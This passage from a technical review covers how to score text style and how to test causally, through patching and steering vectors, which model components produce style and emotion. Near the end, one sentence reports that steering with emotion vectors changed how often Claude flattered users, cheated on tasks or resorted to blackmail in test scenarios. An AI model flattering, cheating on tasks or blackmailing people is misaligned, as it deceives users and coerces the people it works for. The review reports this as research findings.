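| Human readers | Literary or unusual styles | Cost and disagreement | Measure how often readers agree |

Style embeddings, which place texts with similar styles close together, share the classifier's weakness. Patel and colleagues tested whether a model could match a sentence to another in the same style when the alternative had the same content in a different style. Accuracy averaged only 29% with their own embeddings, which they had trained specifically to ignore content. It was 72% on formality, so a scorer that is usable for one style can still fail on others.

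Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language-model judges and found almost no preference for longer answers, a bias that earlier work had reported as large. But position bias varied widely. The least biased judge chose each position almost equally often, while the most biased departed from an even split by 19 percentage points. Two judges gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again but still had a strong position bias, so repeating a judgement can't replace swapping the order of the answers.

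Raw agreement with people also makes judges look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If people call 80% of texts informal, a judge that always answers "informal" agrees with them 80% of the time and has a kappa of 0. On one standard benchmark, the judge with the highest kappa in the study by Norman and colleagues agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51.

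If a patch can change a text's layout, formatting may bias the judges' scores. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges preferred text with markdown formatting (headings, bullets, bold type) in 73–97% of comparisons. Two human annotators preferred it in 57%, though they rated only 30 pairs. An experimenter who is not studying layout should strip the formatting before scoring.

Judges should not know which texts came from the patched model. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave people and language models two versions of a Queneau exercise, one from the book and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched the named style. Swapping the authorship labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3.

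The best scorer also depends on the type of text. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) compared style embeddings with a GPT-4o judge on authorship attribution. For continuations written by a GPT model, the judge did better than the embeddings on fiction (96% against 70%) but worse on spoken language (33% against 100%). A scorer validated on fiction may fail on spoken language.

Human judgments of style are not always reliable. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked readers which of two passages better captured a well-known author's style. When the AI passages came from prompting alone, readers with graduate training in creative writing agreed at a kappa of 0.58, while other college-educated readers agreed at 0.10. An experiment on "Melvillean" prose would therefore need expert readers. An experiment on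 formality may not, since Yu and colleagues' three annotators agreed at above 0.7.

The experimenter should not score the result with anything that was also used to find or select the patch. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) steered a model that imitated Joseph Conrad between calm and stormy prose. They used one probe both to choose among candidate passages and to score the result, which they acknowledge is circular. As a check, the artist who had rated Conrad's novella for them rated a shuffled mix of generated passages and Conrad's, without context. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the artist's ratings of the generated passages. The artist's new ratings of Conrad's passages correlated at 0.74 with the original ones, so the probe agreed with the artist about as well as could be expected given the artist's own consistency.

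### Scoring style, content and fluency separately

Damage to a model can look like a change of style. Wei and colleagues point out that their probe could rate incoherent text as the height of the storm, so they had a language model rate coherence separately. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered texts averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted texts, and their relevance to the topic fell to nearly half.

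The experimenter needs three scores: whether the text has the style, whether it keeps to the requested content, and whether it is fluent. The fluency judge should see only the text, as in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), which hides the prompt and the steering strength. In that paper, fluency held up until about 40% of the maximum strength tested and then collapsed, so testing only one strong setting could have been misleading. To compare interventions fairly, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) adjusts the strength of each until their outputs are equally coherent, then compares their effects.

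Style can also influence the content score, which is supposed to measure only substance. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) changed only the presentation of research ideas and found that general-purpose judges changed their ratings, most of all for clarity and feasibility. Asking the judge whether specific facts are present is therefore safer than asking for an overall rating.

Combining the three scores into one number hides the problem they are meant to reveal. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) found that combinations of traditional measures often had almost no correlation with human ratings of overall quality, and sometimes correlated negatively with them.

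Discarding broken texts can also create a false effect. Suppose an unpatched model writes 50 formal and 50 informal texts, and a patch makes 20 of the informal texts unreadable but changes nothing else. Among the 80 readable texts, 50 are formal, so the formal share appears to have risen from 50% to 62.5%, although no text became more formal. The experimenter can avoid this by dividing the number of texts that are formal, fluent and on topic by all 100 texts, which still gives 50%.

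### How many rollouts the experiment needs

In an adder, one patched run gives an exact result for one pair of questions, and repeating it gives the same number. Sampled texts vary, so the experimenter has to estimate a share from many rollouts. For two independent groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of formal texts without and with the patch. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. The value z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%:

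n = 2.80² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² = 384

The experiment needs about 384 patched and 384 unpatched rollouts. Testing each of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 takes about 55,000 patched rollouts (144 × 384), even if all the tests share one unpatched group. At 100 tokens each, those rollouts take about 5.5 million passes through the model. Testing the same heads on 100 pairs of single-token addition questions takes 14,400 patched passes.

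Several common complications raise the number further.

| Situation | Rollouts per group |
|---|---|
| Rise from 50% to 60%, one test | 384 |
| The same rise, corrected for 144 tests | About 960 |
| The same rise, with a scorer that misjudges 20% of texts of each kind | About 1,080 |
| Rise from 50% to 52%, one test | About 9,800 |

Without a correction, 144 tests at the 5% level would produce about seven false discoveries if no head had any effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 144, which brings the total to about 138,000 patched rollouts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections, which are less strict. The scorer's mistakes shrink the measured effect. If it misjudges a fifth of formal texts and a fifth of informal ones, a true rise from 50% to 60% is measured as a rise from 50%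 to 56%. The last row may be the most realistic for a single head, since many components probably contribute to style.

The formula also assumes independent rollouts, but texts from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the scores of two texts from one prompt have a correlation of 0.1, 384 rollouts from 24 prompts estimate the formal share only about as precisely as 154 independent ones. It is usually better to use more prompts with fewer rollouts each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the formula for several samples per question.

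Using the same prompts and replaying the same sampling noise with and without the patch reduces the number of samples needed. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting the rise from 50% to 60% takes about 192 pairs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a common shortcut for this calculation includes the variance of only one of the two groups and so gives half the correct number. For a comparison of 65% with 60% at a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028 pairs.

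### Screening with a cheaper measure

If patching the whole residual stream at the chosen tokens barely changes the formal share in 384 rollouts, there is little point in testing 144 heads at those tokens.

If the share does move, a measure that takes less compute can narrow the search. The experimenter takes fixed formal and informal versions of a text and measures how much a patch raises the log-probability of the formal version relative to the informal one. This needs no sampling, and attribution patching can estimate the effect for every head from a few passes per pair. The experimenter then tests the ten highest-ranked heads in full rollouts with new prompts. With a correction for ten tests, this takes about 6,500 patched rollouts instead of 138,000.

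The screening may discard the wrong heads because it scores only fixed texts. For example, a head that affects the choice of sentence structure early in a rollout could rank low. Testing a few low-ranked heads in the rollouts gives a rough idea of how much the screening misses.

Testing heads one at a time also misses combined effects. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) found pairs of heads in the smallest GPT-2 whose joint effect on gender bias differed from the sum of their separate effects. They searched for the best set of heads by letting each head be partly patched and using gradients. In GPT-2 medium, this took under two minutes and did nearly as well as a search that added one head at a time, which took about six hours. Their measure uses the probabilities of fixed continuations, so a set found this way would still need testing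 on rollouts.

### Controls

Suppose patching ten heads from formal prompts into informal ones raises the share of formal texts. Four controls help rule out other explanations.

| Control | Expected result if the heads carry formality |
|---|---|
| Patch ten random heads | Much smaller rise |
| Patch the ten heads from a different informal text | No rise |
| Patch the ten heads from a text in another style, such as archaic prose | More archaic texts, but not more formal ones |
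| Repeat the original patch on topics not used to find the heads | Similar rise |

Random sets of heads can have large effects, so it is better to show where the chosen heads rank among many random sets than to compare them with just one. When Yan and colleagues chose 10% of the heads in the smallest GPT-2, the best of 1,000 random sets had 72% of the effect of the set found by the slow search. Experiments that hide words also need random comparisons. *Looking for the Inner Music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) found that hiding common words such as "the" and "of" made it much harder for language models to identify an author, but that hiding the same number of random words did even more harm. The result was therefore not evidence that common words are especially important to style.

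The patch from another informal text corresponds to the matched question that left the carry unchanged. Any rise it causes must come from something other than formality, such as the disturbance of inserting activations from a different text. The experimenter should compare the two patches directly. With 384 rollouts per group, a rise from 50% to 60% is statistically significant and a rise from 50% to 55% is not, but the difference between 60% and 55% is not significant either. If the formal patch gave 60% and the control gave 55%, the experiment would not have shown that the formal text mattered.

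If archaic prose also raises the formal score, the scorer may treat any unusual writing as formal. If archaic prose leads the model to write archaic text instead, the heads may copy whatever style came before, which is broader than the original claim.

New topics are essential because earlier studies, reviewed in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that steering often works poorly outside the prompts used to develop it. For a literary style, the equivalent is a book not used in the search. Hicke and Mimno found that their author classifiers were less accurate on novels withheld from training than on new passages from novels partly included in training. Masking names reduced accuracy on the withheld novels by an average of 9 percentage points in one model and 4 in another.

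If the author is famous, the model may also recognise the passage itself. Without any training on the task, Llama-3-8B named the author of 33% of the short passages that Hicke and Mimno showed it, and 88% of those by Dickens. If the donor text comes from *Moby-Dick*, the patched model might continue a passage it has memorised. A newly written imitation of Melville about a tax office would avoid both the memorised text and the subject of whaling.

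## What causal studies of style and tone have found

Several studies have changed a model's tone by changing its activations, but few show that the model normally produces tone in the same way. Most of the evidence concerns emotion and sentiment, which are easier to score than an author's style but depend partly on content, since a hostile film review makes different claims from a friendly one.

### A circuit for six emotions

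The most complete attempt to find a circuit for tone is *Do LLMs "Feel"?* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They studied anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model.

To hold the content constant, the study used 160 everyday scenarios written by GPT-4o-mini, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. The resulting 480 matched event descriptions contained no explicit emotion words. For example, someone submits a weekly report, and the manager praises it, notes it or asks for a new version. Llama replied to each event in all six emotions, following instructions such as "Always reply in anger", and was limited to two sentences per reply.

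The researchers then built a circuit for each emotion:

1. For each event, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over the six emotions and subtracted this average from each one. Averaging the results over all events gave every emotion a direction in each layer.
2. They ranked neurons by how far each one pushed the activation along the emotion's direction.
3. They zeroed attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how much the activation's projection (its extent along the direction) fell.
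4. They nudged the output of each attention and MLP layer along the direction and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.
5. They selected about 560 heads and neurons, taking more from the layers with larger effects.

Every step measures an effect on the projection onto a direction, not on the text, so the ablation evidence is weaker than it looks. Removing the two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer sharply reduced the projection, while removing random neurons hardly changed it. But the neurons were ranked by how much each adds to the projection, so removing the top ones would reduce it even if the direction had no effect on the words of the reply. For example, if three neurons add 5, 3 and 0.1, removing the top two lowers the projection by 8.

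The generated replies provide a better test. Wang and colleagues removed the emotion instruction and shifted each component in the circuit by its average difference for the target emotion. They compared this with ordinary steering along the emotion's direction. The table shows how often the replies to 480 new events had the target emotion. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the circuit intervention at double strength.

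| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion instruction in the prompt | 98.96% | 91.7% |
| Steering | 91.22% | 32.5% |
| Changing the circuit | 99.65% | 66.2% |

In Llama, changing the circuit succeeded in about 20 more replies out of 2,880 than a plain instruction did. Its lead over steering comes largely from the emotion of surprise, where steering succeeded only 67.71% of the time. The comparison with steering is also uneven, because steering changed ten layers while the circuit covered all 28, and the two interventions were not matched for total size. The result shows that changing the circuit controls emotion very well, but not that choosing individual components works better than using a direction.

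The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each reply and its target emotion and asked it whether the style matched, regardless of whether the content was positive or negative. It rejected most of the steered replies from Qwen, so it wasn't simply agreeing. But the replies were only two sentences long, which gave a model little room to lose the tone or become incoherent, and the researchers didn't score content and fluency separately.

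Steering Qwen worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% of the time for the four negative emotions. When the prompt asked for those negative emotions, the same model expressed them 87–96% of the time. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) also reports that stronger steering produced more emotion in this model. The choice of vector, layers or strength may therefore explain the failure better than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions.

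The circuit did better than steering on Qwen, but its success ranged from 18% for anger to 100% for disgust. A more serious problem is that removing one chosen attention head from each layer reduced the projection by an average of 107, less than the 129 from removing one random head per layer. With ten heads per layer, the chosen heads had the larger effect, 463 against 358. In Qwen, the ranking therefore did little to separate heads that matter for emotion from heads that matter in general.

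### Does control show the normal route?

Adding an angry signal to a set of components can make a reply angry even if the model normally relies on other components. To test whether Llama uses the circuit when it follows "Always reply in anger", a researcher could ablate the circuit with the instruction in place and check whether the replies are still angry. Wang and colleagues ran ablations with the instruction in place but reported only the projection. They also didn't report how replies changed when they added signals of the same size to random heads and neurons. In Llama, the added signals were about as large as the differences that the instructions themselves produced, which is one point in the circuit's favour.

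Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that the size of an intervention matters. They had a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English words into Spanish, two tasks that have one correct answer. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. In the corrupted version, they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might appear with the Spanish word for "cat". They built a steering vector from the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts and added it while the model processed the corrupted ones.

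If steering recreates the state the model reaches by itself, copying the real activation from the correct run should also work. The table gives the effect of each method as a percentage of the effect of a stronger patch, which copied the final token's activation at that layer and all later layers.

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct run | Under 2% | Under 2% |
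| Add the steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Size of the steering vector compared with the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |

The vectors also had almost no effect when scaled down to the size of the natural change. Llama responded mainly to the vector for the right task, but Qwen also responded to several other structured vectors of the same size. Steering therefore succeeded without reproducing the model's normal activation at that layer.

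Shih and colleagues contrast this with an edit that does change the state a model computes from. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves, then edited the internal record of one state without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. This edit is similar to an interchange intervention on a carry. In the first version, adding a steering vector also produced the target state 64% of the time, although at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace where the model stored the state.

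The researchers chose tasks and layers where steering worked well, and neither task involves style, so emotion vectors may behave differently. The same comparison could be used for style because it doesn't require a correct answer. An experimenter could copy the activation from a prompt with an instruction to be angry into one run, add a steering vector of the same size in another, and score the replies from both.

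### Looking for style in individual neurons

Researchers can easily test single neurons by turning them off. *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (2024) did this while a model rewrote sentences to change their formality or politeness. Turning off neurons associated with the original style made the rewrites more likely to have the new style, while turning off those associated with the new style made this less likely. This is good evidence that the two sets of neurons do different things, since general damage would probably not improve the rewrites. But the rewrites became less fluent, and in one example the model produced words typical of the new style without forming a proper sentence.

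*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared how neurons in GPT-2 Medium responded to Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and to GPT-4's imitations of it. Of the 32,768 neurons examined, 27,122 responded differently to the two texts by an ordinary significance test. But removing 50 of the neurons that best distinguished Melville from the imitations raised a style score from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary prose may interfere with writing it.

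The experiment is too weak to support this. The score combines short words, sentence length and commas, all of which could rise in bad prose, and the texts came from only three prompts. The score fell after he removed one neuron or five but rose after he removed ten, a pattern that chance could produce. He did not compare these results with the effect of removing random neurons, and the study gives the largest effect size as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another. Its sample from the unmodified model also follows the opening of *Bartleby* almost word for word. If the baseline is partly memorised Melville, a much higher score is hardly evidence that the new text is more like Melville.

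### A few reusable directions

The evidence on how models produce style fits two interpretations. A model might represent properties such as formality or cheerfulness as a few directions, set the strength of each, and let later layers turn them into words. Or it might select individual words and forms, such as a contraction or a longer word, based on factors specific to each place in the text. In that case, a direction found by averaging many texts would summarise these selections without controlling them in normal use.

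In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a direction for positive and negative sentiment found on one kind of text also works on others. They used template film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", to find the direction with several methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS) and a simple difference in means. The methods gave similar directions. They then swapped only the value along that direction between positive and negative texts. The table shows how often this reversed the preference for a positive or negative answer in Pythia-1.4b, using the best layer for each method.

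| How they found the direction | Template reviews | Real review phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 100% | 53.5% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

A direction learned from a few dozen adjectives changed a model's answers about text that people wrote, which supports reusing such directions on natural text. But it reversed only about half of those answers, and adding dimensions did not help. The difference in means, the usual way to compute a steering vector, transferred much less well than the direction found with distributed alignment search (DAS).

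Tigges and colleagues also removed the DAS direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b. The model's accuracy in classifying review sentences fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the direction accounted for 76% of the accuracy above chance. This is strong evidence that the model uses the direction to recognise sentiment. The evidence that the direction affects the model's writing is much weaker. Adding more of the negative direction made the continuation of a favourable review increasingly negative, but the researchers didn't generate and score a large sample of continuations.

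In short stories about people who love or hate parties, Pythia-2.8b stored some of the sentiment at the comma after the relevant phrase. Patching only the commas reduced the logit difference by 37%, about as much as patching only the words before them (38%). The model seems to summarise a phrase at the comma and use that summary later.

Emotion vectors can also work across images and text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extracted vectors from emotional images and from text. Adding a vector made a model more likely to name the matching emotion and, on average, less likely to name the others. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random vectors of the same size did not separate the emotions in this way. The experiments tested only how a model labels emotions, so they don't show whether the vectors change the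 tone of its writing.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found the widest range of effects from such vectors. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To make a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then tested how 35 of these vectors affected the model's choices between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's preference rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which an option rated 200 points higher than another wins about three times out of four.

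This supports the idea that the model has general emotion concepts that it uses for many purposes. It also means that an emotion vector affects more than tone. The same researchers found that steering with emotion vectors changed how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. Someone who adds a vector to make replies sound calmer should check whether the model's decisions change as well as its wording.

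### Many choices that depend on context

Steering works much less evenly across writing styles than its success with emotions might suggest. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested 36 styles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. It used the persona-vector method, in which a researcher describes a trait and a language model turns the description into prompts that encourage or discourage it. The replies to the two sets of prompts then give a steering vector in the usual way.

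| Among the ten most effective in both models | Among the ten least effective in both models |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Tweet style |
| Step-by-step structure | Third-person perspective |
| Formal tone | Question-and-answer structure |
| Informal tone | Rhyme |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional expressions |
| Words in capitals | Screenplay format |

The successful styles mostly affect a whole reply or follow patterns that chat models often produce anyway. Many of the others matter only at certain points, such as the end of a line. This supports the view that some styles consist of local choices, but the method could also have caused the difference. It averages activations over every token in a reply, which dilutes anything present at only a few tokens, and then adds the same vector throughout. Lindsey and colleagues changed a rhyme in Claude by intervening only at the line break, so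 rhyme can have a controllable representation that an average vector would miss.

The vectors also transferred unreliably between tasks. Subbiah and colleagues extracted them from replies to short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and then used them for summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries, although tweet style became stronger. The two settings used different judges and scales, which may explain part of the gap. But different scoring would not easily explain why the direction of the change varied by style.

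Combining vectors caused further problems. When the researchers applied up to four at once, the styles became weaker as they added more vectors, with all four methods they tried. Methods that expressed the styles more strongly tended to make the text less coherent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes more encouraging work that combined vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits. Both results could be right, since broad traits may interfere with each other less than detailed instructions about form do. Separate style controls would be much more useful if they could be combined freely, but the evidence that they can is still mixed.

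A steering vector with a positive average effect may still do nothing on some inputs and push others in the wrong direction, according to earlier work reviewed in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Such reversals should be rare if one direction controlled a style in every text. Researchers should therefore report the share of texts that moved in the intended direction as well as the average change.

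Sofroniew and colleagues' results fit parts of both interpretations. Their emotion vectors are reusable, but the model activates them according to what it is reading or about to write. At the token just before Claude's reply, the vectors predicted the reply's emotion with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 at the end of the user's message. This result comes from only eight prompts and the first 20 tokens of each reply. The researchers then searched for a signal representing a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker was hiding it or discussing something else. Their probe worked on test dialogues like those used in training but detected little recognisable emotion in ordinary documents. They conclude that the model probably retrieves emotional information from earlier tokens when it needs it.

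### Does style have a location?

The layers where style appears can depend on how researchers measure it, although they often describe it as a late-layer process. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) compared encoders, which read a whole passage at once and do not write text. The models had the same starting network and training data but used different rules to decide whether two passages had the same author. One rule averages all the token vectors in each passage before comparing the passages, while another matches tokens individually. The averaging model found 12% of the matching passages in its top 20 results, and the token-matching model found 49%.

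Probes could read word length, punctuation and the frequency of common words about equally well from all the models, including one with no training on authorship, so the difference in performance must come from something other than how easily a probe can read these features. The researchers then replaced a layer's activations on a passage by the wrong authors with those from a passage by the right ones. They report that this reliably restored the right ranking from layer 10 in the averaging model and from layer 16 in the token-matching model.

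On this evidence, authorship has no fixed location even in networks that start out identical. However, the patching result is hard to reconcile with the method as the paper describes it. If a patch replaces a layer's activations at every token, the later layers should compute exactly what they would for the right authors' passage. Patching any layer should therefore restore the token-matching model's ranking, but patching its early layers did worse than chance. The layer numbers need an independent check, and the sample of 148 sets of passages is small, though the probe results do not depend on the patch.

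Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, examined how Llama-3.3-70B represents a conversation partner's expertise, which the model must infer from the partner's writing. A probe for expertise was most accurate at layer 8 of 80, where it reached 79%. The researchers then copied the difference between two partners' dialogues into the last token before a reply. Patching at layer 8 had almost no effect on the final layer, while patching at layer 36 produced 86% of the full effect.

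The early result shows that the readable signal at that token does not determine the later state. The late result is less informative because a late patch would appear effective for almost any property. Adding the full difference makes the activation at that token identical to the one from the other dialogue, and a later patch leaves fewer layers to change it again. The experiment used 28 artificial dialogues and measured activations and next-token predictions, so it doesn't show where the model adapts the style of a complete reply.

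Researchers have not yet done equivalent experiments on literary style in a model as it writes. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) searched 82,944 sparse-autoencoder features for ones that accompany recurring habits in generated books, but treats them only as candidate explanations. Rezaei and colleagues came closer to a usable set-up by training GPT-Neo to write like five novelists. A short tag at the start of each sentence indicates which author to imitate, and measurements of attention and gradients suggest that the tag continues to influence later words. They did not patch any components, but their model provides unusually well-matched inputs because an experimenter can change the tag from Austen to Melville and leave every other word the same.

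Such a model could help show whether style depends on reusable directions or local choices. A researcher could find the direction that best controls semicolons when the tag changes, then test whether it also changes sentence length and archaic pronouns on new subjects. If it did, and matched random directions did not, the model would probably have a shared representation of the author's style. If each feature needed its own direction, "Melvillean" would be a label for a set of features that the model represents separately.
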